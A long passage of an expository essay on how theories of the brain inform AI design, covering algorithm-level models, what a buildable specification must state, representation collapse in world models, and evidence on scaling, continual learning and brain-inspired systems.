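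They then applied standard methods of neuroscience. They disabled the transistors one at a time, as if studying brain damage, and found some whose loss stopped one game but not the others. A transistor needed only for Donkey Kong performs some elementary operation that the other games happened not to need, so it would be misleading to call it a Donkey Kong transistor. The activity of some transistors followed the brightness of the picture, although these transistors did not represent brightness in any useful sense. They also used the method that Hake and colleagues applied to the brain scans.

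The analyses found some real structure, including repeated types of circuit and the clock signal that keeps the chip in step. But none revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions, which is what an engineer would mean by understanding the chip.

Brains differ from chips in ways that may help neuroscientists. Losing one neuron rarely eliminates any of an animal's behaviors, and evolution did not produce separate programs for the cortex to run. The chip study also applied its methods without a hypothesis. Someone who suspected that the chip ran stored instructions could have looked for where it held the current instruction, and with perfect recordings would probably have found it.

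Neuroscience has had a success of this kind with the reward prediction error. Reinforcement learning researchers had worked it out as an algorithm before Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague used it in 1997 to explain recordings of dopamine neurons, and neuroscientists had not arrived at the formula from the recordings alone.

### Attempts at the middle level

These difficulties all concern Marr's middle level, the level of algorithms. In *Creating Intelligence*, Overmann (2026) calls this the middle level problem. Neuroscientists can describe a single molecule in great detail but know little about what the brain as a whole computes, and even less about the procedures it uses. Marr tried to fill the gap in 1970 by deriving cortical circuits from mathematical principles. His theory was wrong, though Plebe credits him with taking the development of circuits seriously, which later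 theories mostly neglected.

Overmann proposes a memory that stores sets of active neurons. Given part of a stored set, the memory finds the rest. He argues that the cortex and the cerebellum both run this algorithm, citing as evidence that it needs only about 50 lines of code. Short programs are easier to evolve than long ones, but many have nothing to do with the brain. The method can classify handwritten digits, but basic language processing is still a goal.

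Spaun, a brain model that Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, has 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, in groups that stand for regions such as the visual cortex, the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia. It takes images of digits and symbols as input and draws its answers with a simulated arm. It performs eight tasks, including copying a digit, repeating a list, counting and completing a pattern, and switches between them in response to a symbol. Like people, it remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. It records the order of items using a compressed form of the multiplication of roles and words described earlier. A 2018 version with 6.6 million neurons can also follow simple instructions.

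Spaun is a specification, in the sense that two teams could build it and get the same behaviour. But Eliasmith's group calculated most of its connection strengths in advance from the functions they wanted each region to compute. Spaun learns which of several choices gives the most reward, but it could not learn to read or play chess. It shows how a brain-like system might carry out a set of mental operations, but does not explain how a brain would acquire them.

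O'Reilly's Axon models are built around learning. They are networks of spiking neurons that learn by the temporal derivative rule, and O'Reilly reports that they learn a wide range of tasks modelled on psychology experiments. Anyone can run many of them in a web browser. An earlier model from his group, without spikes, learned to predict short films of moving objects and came to group the objects by shape without being given the categories. Axon therefore has a learning rule and a training signal, and the whole-mind version would combine such networks with models of the basal ganglia and hippocampus. So far the tasks have been demonstrated separately, not in one system that learns them all.

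Granier and colleagues offer a recipe for building a model of the cortex. The modeller defines the types of cell, then the types of connection between them. Three tables record which types of cell connect to which, one for connections within an area and two for signals up and down between areas. A fourth table lists which areas connect and which of these patterns each link follows. With ten types of cell, the first three tables have 300 entries in total, and for 180 areas the fourth has 32,400. This is far more compact than a list of the cortex's synapses. But every type of connection also needs a function that changes its strength, and the modeller has to supply that function.

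Builders of AI agents have instead filled in an outline with a trained network. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), by Theodore Sumers, Shunyu Yao and colleagues, borrows from Soar to organise programs built around a language model. The text in the model's input serves as working memory, and separate stores hold past events, facts and skills. On each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them and carries one out. Voyager, a program that plays the game Minecraft, works this way. It prompts a language model to write code for a task such as mining iron, tests the code in the game, and saves what works for reuse.

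Agents of this kind can now do long practical tasks, such as writing and testing software. The outline supplies the organisation, but nearly all the competence comes from the language model, which learned by backpropagation from huge amounts of text. In the older cognitive architectures, people had to write most of the rules and facts by hand. The components of the Common Model became far more useful once a general learner supplied their content, which suggests that the outline's problem was more a lack of content than a wrong design.

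### How outlines and details narrow the search

Defenders of outlines can answer that the parts make sense only within a theory of the whole. The psychologist Allen Newell complained in 1973 that experiments on isolated questions would never add up to a theory of the mind, and urged his colleagues to build complete models. An outline can also rule out designs. If each cycle selects only one deliberate act, then when two decisions are needed at the same time, one must wait. People show such a delay when they respond to a tone and a light in quick succession, so a design that makes any number of deliberate choices at once is a poor model of a person. Sutton's outline rules out any agent that stops learning after training, but continued learning is a requirement he places on intelligence, and systems that don't meet it can still be very capable.

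Researchers who work on detailed brain models can reply that biology also rules out some algorithms. The weight transport problem, for example, rules out a direct copy of backpropagation in the brain.

Detail about a circuit is most useful when combined with a hypothesis about what the circuit is for. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues showed this in 2024 with the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They knew which of its 64 cell types connect to which, but not the strengths of the connections or the properties of the cells. They built a network with that wiring and trained it by gradient descent to detect motion in videos. The trained network's predictions of how individual cell types respond agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. The researchers could choose the training task because the function of these cells was already clear, whereas most areas of the cortex have no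 single known task.

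## What a design must specify before it can be built

To build a working system from an outline of a mind, a designer has to settle every choice that affects how the system will behave. Several researchers have listed the ingredients of a learner, but their lists are too short to build from.

### Four lists of ingredients

Cannell's universal learner starts with a prior, a utility function and a learning algorithm. In *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues instead listed objective functions, learning rules and architectures. Engineers design these three parts of a neural network and leave the weights to training, and Richards and colleagues suggested describing the brain in the same terms. Marblestone's list in Asterisk is almost identical, but it replaces objectives with "training signals", which he considers the least explored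 of the three.

Byrnes's list in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* also includes inference, his term for how signals turn into outputs, and settings such as learning speed. These settings can change with age, as in the sensitive periods of childhood, or from moment to moment, when the brain releases chemicals such as acetylcholine.

| Ingredient | Cannell | Richards and colleagues | Marblestone | Byrnes |
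|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Part of the prior | Architecture | Architecture | Network architecture |
| How connections change | Learning algorithm | Learning rule | Learning rule | Learning algorithm |
| What counts as doing well | Utility function | Objective | Training signal | Supervisory signals from outside the learner |
| How knowledge becomes output | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item | Inference algorithm |
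| Settings | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item | Settings that can change over time |

Cannell's prior is so broad that two readers could accept it and build different machines. None of the lists has a separate item for the format in which one part of the system passes information to another, or for the order of the system's experience. These omissions matter little to someone explaining a brain, which already has both, but a builder has to supply the format and the order.

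### A fuller list

A builder needs at least ten things, and leaving any of them out causes a specific problem.

1. The format of representations. Suppose one vision module gives a cup's position in centimetres from the edges of the table, and another gives its angle and distance from the robot. Both can be accurate, but a planner built for the first would reach to the wrong place when connected to the second.
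2. The wiring and interfaces between modules. If a robot pushes a cup left as often as right, a predictor that does not receive the robot's commands can only average the two, so it will predict that the cup stays where it is.
3. A training signal for each module. A module without one learns nothing, unless errors from another module reach it and train it for that module's purposes. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) compares two versions of a system that learns to predict the world and choose actions together. In one, errors in the actions can change the world model, and in the other they cannot.
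4. The learning rule. A team that chose a Hebbian rule could not rely on the system to correct its mistakes.
5. The inference procedure. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating rose from 3,055 to 5,185 when it searched through possible moves, although its weights were the same.
6. Memory and timescales. A single photograph of a ball in the air does not show which way the ball is moving, so a system that remembers only the latest image cannot predict where it will land.
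7. The choice of action. Suppose an agent always picks the lever with the highest estimated reward. It starts with an estimate of 0 for two levers, tries one and receives 1. It will never try the other, even if that one pays 5.
8. The starting state. If the same agent starts with an estimate of 10 for both levers, the first disappoints it, so it tries the second as well.
9. The settings and their schedule. Suppose the target of the one-weight unit from the opening section alternates between 2 and −1. With a step of half the error, the weight swings between 1 and 0 for ever. If the step shrinks from the whole error to a half, then a third, and so on, the weight settles at the average, 0.5.
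10. The content and order of experience. If the same unit, with a constant step of half the error, receives the target 2 a hundred times and then −1 a hundred times, its weight ends at −1 and keeps almost no trace of the earlier target.

### Why every design has a prior

Several of these items together make up a learner's prior. The digit-guessing game in the opening section showed why every design needs one, and counting possibilities shows the same for larger problems. Suppose a forager describes mushrooms by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red, so there are 1,024 kinds. She knows which of 1,000 kinds are safe. Each of the other 24 could be safe or poisonous, so about 17 million possible worlds (2²⁴) fit everything she knows. Each of those 24 kinds is safe in exactly half of these worlds, so any rule she uses to guess will get 12 of the 24 right on average across them.

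David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, shows that every learning method makes the same average number of errors on inputs it has not seen, if all possible relations between inputs and answers are counted equally.

If a design does not specify its prior, the prior still exists and depends on whatever starting weights, wiring and settings the builders happen to choose. Two teams that choose differently can build systems that give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs on new inputs.

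### A world model with two observations

One instruction in LeCun's outline is, in effect, to learn a world model that predicts the next state in an abstract representation. Suppose the only observations are the numbers 1 and 3, which always alternate. An encoder turns each observation into a code, and a predictor guesses the next code from the current one. The training signal is the squared difference between the guess and the actual next code. Predicting codes instead of raw observations lets the system ignore irrelevant details, such as the movement of every leaf in a video.

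The system can satisfy this signal without learning anything. If the encoder maps both numbers to 0 and the predictor always answers 0, every prediction is perfect. Researchers call this failure "collapse."

One remedy is to add a penalty for codes that are too similar:

penalty = 1 − standard deviation of the codes, or 0 if that is negative

The standard deviation measures how far the codes typically are from their average. If every code is 0, the standard deviation is also 0, so the empty solution now has a penalty of 1. The encoder x − 2 turns 1 into −1 and 3 into 1. These codes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their penalty is 0. A predictor that flips the sign correctly turns each code into the other. The total loss is then 0, and the system has learned how 1 and 3 are related.

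But the instruction still allows many encoders. The encoder 2 − x also incurs no penalty, and neither does 2 × (x − 2), because a larger spread is not penalized. Some programs calculate the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the number of observations, and in those programs an encoder of about 0.71 × (x − 2) incurs no penalty either. All these systems make the same predictions, but a planner built for one could not use the codes of another.

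Other solutions with zero training loss differ in what they predict for new inputs. If the system with the encoder x − 2 is given a 5, which was not in its training data, it produces the code 3 and predicts −3, the code for the number −1. Another encoder could assign −1 to every number below 2 and 1 to every number above it. It also has zero training loss, but after a 5 it predicts only that the next number will be below 2. The data and the training signal don't distinguish between these systems, so the prior must determine which one is learned.

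The starting state can also decide whether the system learns anything. Let the encoder be w × (x − 2) and let the predictor multiply by p. Then the code of 1 is −w, the code of 3 is w, and the prediction error without the penalty is:

squared error = w² × (1 + p)²

This is zero if w is 0, which is collapse, or if p is −1, which is the right answer. With gradient descent in very small steps, each step lowers w² and (1 + p)² by the same amount, so whichever starts smaller reaches zero first. If w starts at 0.5 and p at 0, they start at 0.25 and 1, and the code collapses. If w starts at 2, with p still at 0, they start at 4 and 1, so the system learns to flip the sign and w ends at about 1.7.

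### Remedies for collapse

Many image systems prevent collapse with a second copy of the encoder. The main encoder learns to predict the copy's codes, and the copy gradually moves towards the main encoder. The main encoder cannot reduce its error by shrinking the target, because each update treats the target as fixed. In the two-number world, a start with w at 0.5 and p at 0, which led to collapse before, now ends with p at −1 and w at about 1.1. But nothing in the training signal rules out collapse, and a start with p at 0.6 still leads to it.

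*VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) used explicit penalties instead. It trained a network to produce nearly the same code for two versions of each photograph with different cropping and colours. The same variance penalty as in the example keeps each number in the code spread out across a batch of images. A covariance penalty keeps different numbers in the code from varying together. Without it, a network could satisfy the variance penalty by repeating one useful number throughout the code.

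Researchers tested which parts of the design were necessary by training networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. After 100 passes through the data, they trained a simple classifier on each network's codes and measured its accuracy. Some networks had no slow copy but still treated the target code as fixed while learning, a method known as stop-gradient.

| Protection against collapse | Accuracy |
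|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| Variance penalty | 57.5% |
| Variance and covariance penalties | 68.6% |
| Fixed target | Collapse |
| Fixed target and predictor | 35.1% |
| Fixed target, predictor and batch normalisation | 67.9% |
| Slow copy, fixed target, predictor and batch normalisation | 69.3% |
| The same, plus the variance penalty | 70.2% |

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activity by its average and spread over a batch of images. Adding it to the network with a fixed target and a predictor nearly doubled the accuracy. The two penalties did almost as well as the slow copy, and their purpose is easier to explain. Bardes and colleagues suspect that the older methods allow a very slow collapse, because the variance penalty slightly improved even the best of them.

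Small details of a penalty matter too. Penalties on low standard deviation and low variance act very differently on a code that has nearly collapsed, though an outline might treat them as interchangeable because variance is the square of standard deviation and both are zero for an empty code. Suppose w has fallen to 0.01 and p is 0 in the two-number world. The prediction error pulls w towards zero with a strength of 0.02. With a weight of 0.3, a penalty on low standard deviation pushes back with a strength of 0.3, so the code recovers, but a penalty on low variance pushes back with only 0.006, and the code collapses.

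Dizayee (2026), in *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, tested this with a real network on small photographs in ten categories. With the default weight of 1, the variance and standard-deviation versions both reached about 89.5% accuracy. The variance version collapsed at weights of 0.35 and below, while the standard-deviation version worked at 0.01 and collapsed at 0.003. At a weight of 100, training broke down with both versions. For the first 35 to 50 passes through the data, runs near the thresholds that eventually succeeded looked just like runs that were collapsing, so a team that stopped early would have rejected a working design.

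### The LeJEPA objective

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaced these protections with one penalty that pushes the whole distribution of the codes towards an isotropic Gaussian, a cloud of points that follows the same bell curve in every direction. To measure how far the codes are from this shape, the program picks about a thousand random directions, works out how far each code lies along each one, and compares the results with the bell curve. If the codes followed the curve in every possible direction, the whole cloud would be an isotropic Gaussian.

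Balestriero and LeCun chose a Gaussian distribution for the codes because the designer does not know what people will later use them for. If the codes vary much more in some directions than in others, evenly spread codes will always do better on some later task. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the Gaussian minimises the worst-case error.

The method has a single weight, which balances the penalty against the prediction error. Earlier image systems do no better than chance if they lose both the predictor and the slow copy, but the new system worked without either. About 50 networks of eight types all scored between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-category test. The choice of crops mattered more than the type of network. With four views of each photograph, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.3% when two of the views were large crops and 53.1% when only one was.

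Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, argue that the penalty is too weak and its target too strict. To show that it is too weak, they built batches of 256 codes, each 64 numbers long, that varied in only 32 independent directions, and adjusted them to score as well as possible. 90% of these batches still passed the penalty's statistical test for being Gaussian. Using more random directions did not help, but using larger batches did.

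Das and Chaudhari consider the Gaussian target too strict because the worst-case proof covers every possible later task, whereas natural tasks have structure that uneven codes can exploit. This is the no-free-lunch problem again, since a code that is safe for any task is not the best one for natural tasks. The Gaussian target also makes a code's length independent of its direction. Training to reduce prediction error works against this by giving ambiguous images shorter codes, which they think is useful information. Their own penalty controls lengths and angles separately without forcing them to be independent. On ImageNet it matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes and ended 1.8 points higher. They also report that LeJEPA's accuracy varied by up to 7.7 points with its single weight, so a specification has to give that weight's value.

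### Codes that vary but leave out what matters

World models add another difficulty, because a penalty on spread does not determine what the codes should contain. Suppose each episode in the two-number world also has a fixed background, either dark or light. An encoder could assign −1 to every dark scene and 1 to every light one, and a predictor could always predict no change. The predictions would be perfect and the penalty zero, but the codes would contain nothing about the sequence of 1s and 3s.

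*Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) calls a failure of this sort static collapse. The researchers trained world models on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube, then replaced the distant background with random images. This irrelevant variation was enough to cause the failure, even though the robot, the cube and their motion stayed the same. According to *AVL-JEPA* (2026), most existing remedies protect only overall statistics such as variance, so codes can still lose information about what actions cause.

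One response is to use the actions themselves as protection. Suppose pressing a button swaps 1 and 3, while waiting changes nothing. If the codes record only the background, nobody can tell from the codes before and after an action which one the agent took. If training requires the action to be identifiable from the codes, they have to include the number. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) uses a training signal of this kind, which makes the encoder keep whatever distinguishes the effects of different actions, without imposing a particular shape on the codes.

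The older method, the slow copy, is still useful. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning*, codes trained without protection against collapse kept little more than one independent direction of variation. The slow copy and the Gaussian penalty both prevented this, and the slow copy did better. A design must therefore specify how to prevent collapse, because the best method depends on what else the system has to learn.

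### Could two teams build the same system?

A practical test of a specification is to give it to two competent teams, who cannot consult each other or the author's code, and compare what they build. The systems will not be identical, since most networks start with random weights, but a fair standard is that they differ no more than two runs by the same team. This can be strict, because Bardes and colleagues found that three runs from different random starts differed by less than 0.1 points. The comparison should also include situations outside the training data, where differences in the prior appear.

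Published methods can fail this test even when they include equations. PLDM, an earlier world model, uses penalties like those in VICReg. When Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues set out to compare their own system with it in *LeWorldModel* (2026), they found two penalties in PLDM's code that its paper does not mention. The best of the 256 weight combinations they tried gave one of these penalties a weight of 0.7, so a team working only from the PLDM paper would have built a different system.

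A design must also specify the exact formulas its weights apply to, because copying the weights alone would produce a different design. The VICReg paper gives weights of 25, 25 and 1 for prediction, variance and covariance. Dizayee used a library that averages the terms differently, so nearly the same balance there takes weights of 1, 0.5 and 41.

LeWorldModel itself specifies much more. It is a small version of the world model in LeCun's outline, with an encoder and a predictor that learn together from recorded images and actions. The table compares how much of a design LeWorldModel specifies with how much Byrnes specifies in his account of the brain, one of the most detailed proposals for a whole mind.

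| Item | LeWorldModel | Byrnes's account |
|---|---|---|
| Format of representations | A code of 192 numbers for each image | Learned patterns of activity, in no particular format |
| Wiring and interfaces | Sizes of both networks; actions enter every layer of the predictor | Two subsystems and the kinds of signal between them |
| Training signals | Prediction error plus 0.1 times the LeJEPA penalty | Many inborn signals, with only a few worked out, such as laughter |
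| Learning rule | Gradient descent through the whole system | Open |
| Inference procedure | Predict the next code from up to three past images | Open |
| Memory and timescales | One or three past images, with five actions between images | Open |
| Choice of action | Generate 300 random plans, keep the best 30, generate new plans around them and repeat | Continue with thoughts that seem likely to turn out well |
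| Starting state | No pretrained weights; connections that bring in actions start at zero | No useful output |
| Settings and schedule | Values for most settings | Different for each region and age, without values |
| Experience | 10,000 or 20,000 recorded episodes per task, with ten passes through them | The life of an animal |

Two teams could probably build versions of LeWorldModel that behave alike, though they would have to fill some gaps. The paper's list of implementation details omits the learning rate and the exact version of gradient descent, and it gives the number of past images for only three of the four tasks. One passage sets 30 rounds of planning for all tasks, while another sets 30 for one task and 10 for the rest. These gaps may matter little, since Maes and colleagues report that performance barely changed with the number of random directions in the penalty and remained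 competitive with another type of encoder.

The design is this complete partly because its scope is narrow. Each copy learns one task from recordings, and the user supplies the goal as an image. It plans only 25 steps ahead before taking a new observation, and it stops learning when training ends. Even within this scope, its prior suits some environments better than others. Its success rate at pushing a block into position was 18% higher than PLDM's, but it did worse than PLDM at the simplest task, finding the way between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty spreads the codes over many dimensions, whereas a position in the rooms needs only two.

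Byrnes's account is not specific enough to build from, and he does not present it as a finished design. Marblestone, who finds it persuasive, writes in Asterisk that some of its central hypotheses are not "fully biologically or algorithmically fleshed out". Two teams could accept the whole account and still have to invent a learning rule, a way of representing thoughts and nearly all the inborn signals. The signals would probably cause the largest differences between their systems, because in Byrnes's theory they help determine what a system wants.

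## Do machines need the brain's architecture to learn generally?

Engineers built the most capable AI systems of 2026 without a settled account of how the brain works. Large language models are transformers trained by backpropagation, and little in their design comes from neuroscience. Some researchers conclude that general methods will be enough, given sufficient data and computing power. Byrnes, LeCun and Hawkins expect machines to need something closer to the brain's design before they can plan well, keep learning and manage with little data. Marblestone thinks engineers should borrow only the brain's training signals.

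### General methods and scale

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped for a while, until a simpler method overtook those programs by making better use of faster computers. He concluded that the contents of a mind are too complicated to write down, and that designers should build in only search and learning, the general methods that can discover those contents.

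The spread of the transformer is the best evidence for his view. Google researchers designed it in 2017 to translate text. It works on sequences, so engineers can use it for other data by cutting the data into pieces, such as small squares of a photograph or short slices of a recording. For its 2023 robot controller, RT-2, Google DeepMind wrote arm movements as strings of numbers, so a network that had learned from text and images on the web could output movements as text. In situations that its robot training had not covered, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked the web training.

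More training data can also replace part of a prior, so a good prior matters most when data is scarce. A convolutional network has an assumption about images built into its wiring, and a transformer assumes much less. In 2020 Google researchers found that transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million photographs, but more accurate when trained on 300 million.

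OpenAI researchers measured what scale buys in the same year. As they trained larger language models on more text, the error in predicting the next word fell along a smooth curve:

error = constant × computation^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation reduces the error by about 11%. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. Later researchers found more efficient training methods, and improvement remained predictable, but it still required a lot of computation.

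### Predicted limits that failed

Several sceptics named things that language models would never do, and the models then did them. In January 2022 LeCun said that no language model, however large, could learn from text that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because he thought no text explained this. Within a year OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

In 2023 LeCun gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is:

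(1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 1,000, this is about 0.004%, so long answers should almost always fail if the model never recovers from a mistake, as the formula assumes. If it instead gets back on course with probability *r* at each token, then in the long run it is on course *r* ÷ (*r* + *e*) of the time. With *r* at 10% that is 91%, however long the answer is. Current models run the code they write, read the error messages and try again, so recovery is a large part of how they work.

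In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a set of coloured-grid puzzles to test whether a system could work out a new rule from a few examples. Language models did badly on them for years. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet accepted the result but said GPT-4 could not have matched it with extra computation alone, because o3 differs in producing long chains of reasoning before it answers. He had misjudged how long the puzzles would last, but o3's success partly supported his view that the method had to change.

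Byrnes's version of the limit is about discovery. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (January 2026), he argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating people, so they cannot go far beyond what people already know, as whole societies can. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists the generalised version of the result among the year's advances. Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end. Byrnes could answer that he was comparing models with billions of people inventing language and science from nothing, which he thinks billions of today's models could not do. The proof does not refute that claim, but a proof that had eluded mathematicians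 since 1859 is hard to describe as imitation.

### What the best models still do badly

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software work. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

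The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human task times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But if those times are off by as much as skilled people differ from one another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

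Models also do worse on ordinary work than their benchmark scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style task lengths estimated from models' benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google report from inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave six models some of its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the institute expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of capabilities.

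Weak judgment may explain some of the gap. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Perception is another weak point. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on one try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with images than with text. The test is slightly biased towards finding errors, because each family of four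 questions was developed from one that at least one model had already got wrong.

Other tests point to the same source of errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual questions. The model misread what was visible in 53% of them, missed something the picture implied in 41%, and made a logical error in only 5%. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that 16% of its 2,876 visual questions were too hard for all eight models in all three runs. The researchers calculated that figure before adding GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that then ranked first in 11 of 21 abilities.

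*FlowBench* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that these failures mean machines need a built-in sense of space. It tests whether people and models can work out the new layout of a scene after something in it moves. People answered 87.2% of questions about relative position correctly and 71.3% of questions that required judging a distance against a threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and 85.6%, although it has no component designed for three-dimensional geometry. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions, and *FlowBench* does not establish whether scale, data or something else explains the result.

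### Learning after training ends

The case for a brain-like design is stronger for continual learning. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it can use new information only while that information is in its input. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025, Sutton argued that such a model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an agent needs to predict what will happen. The model doesn't adjust when the outcome is unexpected, he argued, so it cannot learn on the job. This criticism is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, because Sutton regards human text as another form of human knowledge that learning from experience will overtake.

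*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much systems improve through experience. In one task, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing labels, such as prices in cents for some products and dollars for others. A system that works out the labels early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

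To separate learning from ability, the researchers also ran each system with no memory of earlier questions:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves with memory, so one that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the whole record of earlier questions kept in its input, had the highest gain across six kinds of task, at 25.4%. The same model with a notepad it had to maintain gained 18.2%. A system that builds up a written playbook cost more than any other and gained 8.6%. Models often held on to early mistakes even when the feedback contradicted them. Asawa and colleagues tested models from the spring of 2026, so the newest ones may do better.

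The alternative is to keep changing the weights, which brings back the problem of forgetting. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of it to one place in a language model. Training raises the score of each word that comes next and slightly lowers the scores of all the others, so the score of a word that never occurs in the new text is only pushed down. The pushes are tiny, but Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, divides each change by the typical size of recent changes to the same weight. A steady push of 0.001 becomes 0.001 ÷ 0.001 = 1, the same as a steady push of 0.5. As a result, the model forgets words merely because they are absent from the new text.

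A one-line change to the Adam optimizer removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in each of the seven settings where training was stable. The largest model had only 12 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and much of the forgetting remained. Still, the researchers found the problem by studying the network, and their fix has no counterpart in the brain.

World models are also starting to learn after training. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model by Wang, LeCun and colleagues that adjusts while it plans, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

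### What brain-inspired systems have achieved

The link with neuroscience was closer in the early 2010s. Asterisk describes DeepMind's Atari program of 2013 as perhaps the high point of optimism about copying the brain. The program stored its recent moves and their results and trained on random samples of them, much as the hippocampus replays past events. Random sampling helps because neighbouring moments in a game are nearly identical, and a network trained on them in order would forget earlier situations, as the one-weight unit forgot its first target. The idea also came from computer science, where Long-Ji Lin had introduced replay to reinforcement learning in 1992 to make better use of scarce experience.

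| System | Idea it shares with accounts of the brain | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Atari program (2013) | Replay of stored experience | Beat an expert player at three of seven games | Beat earlier learning programs at six of the seven |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Planning with a learned model | Median score of 109% of a human tester's on 26 Atari games after two hours of play | The Atari program's successor needed about 500 times as much play for similar scores |
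| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | Predicting abstract codes instead of raw images | Picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65% | Octo, a network that imitates demonstrations, managed 15% and 10% |
| Monty (2025) | Movement and reference frames | Recognised 77 household objects in new orientations | A vision transformer needed vastly more computation and forgot earlier objects |

EfficientZero supports the claim that a learned model of the world reduces the data an agent needs. DreamerV3, a world-model agent published in *Nature* in 2025, showed that the approach can also be general. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human play.

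V-JEPA 2, from a team at Meta that included LeCun, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from 62 hours of robot recordings. It then controlled robot arms in two laboratories that the recordings did not cover. The user gave it a picture of the goal and, for picking and placing, also pictures of the steps in between, so the system did not have to divide those tasks up itself. In 2026 Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 raised grasping success by 20 points. LeCun had by then left to found AMI Labs, which raised about a billion dollars in March 2026 to build world models.

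Monty is the only system in the table designed to copy the cortex's circuits at all closely. It learned each object from 14 directions and stores it as a separate map of features and locations, so a new object cannot overwrite an old one. When Leadholm and colleagues taught objects one at a time, Monty retained what it had learned while the transformer quickly forgot. But the test was run in simulation, with exact information about the sensor's position, and used 77 isolated objects rather than a real setting such as a kitchen. It therefore shows only that reference frames solve one problem efficiently.

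The other three systems are conventional neural networks trained by backpropagation. Their success supports a general design that includes a world model or a memory that replays events, but it provides very little evidence about the cortex's wiring or learning rule.

### How many words does it take?

Estimates of how many words a child hears range from about 2 million to 7 million a year. At 5 million a year, a child has heard 50 million words by age ten. Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 language model, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 220,000 times as many.

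BabyLM, an annual competition that started in 2023, tests how much machines can learn from roughly as many words as a child encounters. Entrants train on at most 100 million words. In the first year, the best entry picked the grammatical sentence out of a pair about 85% of the time, about the same as Llama 2, which had trained on 2 trillion tokens. So a transformer can learn the grammar these tests measure without trillions of words. However, the winning network went through its text many times, which no child can do, and grammar is only part of what a child learns from talk.

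LeCun objects that the comparison leaves out sight. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the roughly two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes, which is more than all the text used to train Llama 3. Most of this visual data is repetitive, though, and people born blind learn to speak and reason without it. They still have touch, hearing and years of practice at acting on the world, so the calculation cannot show which part of a child's experience makes up for getting fewer words than a language model.

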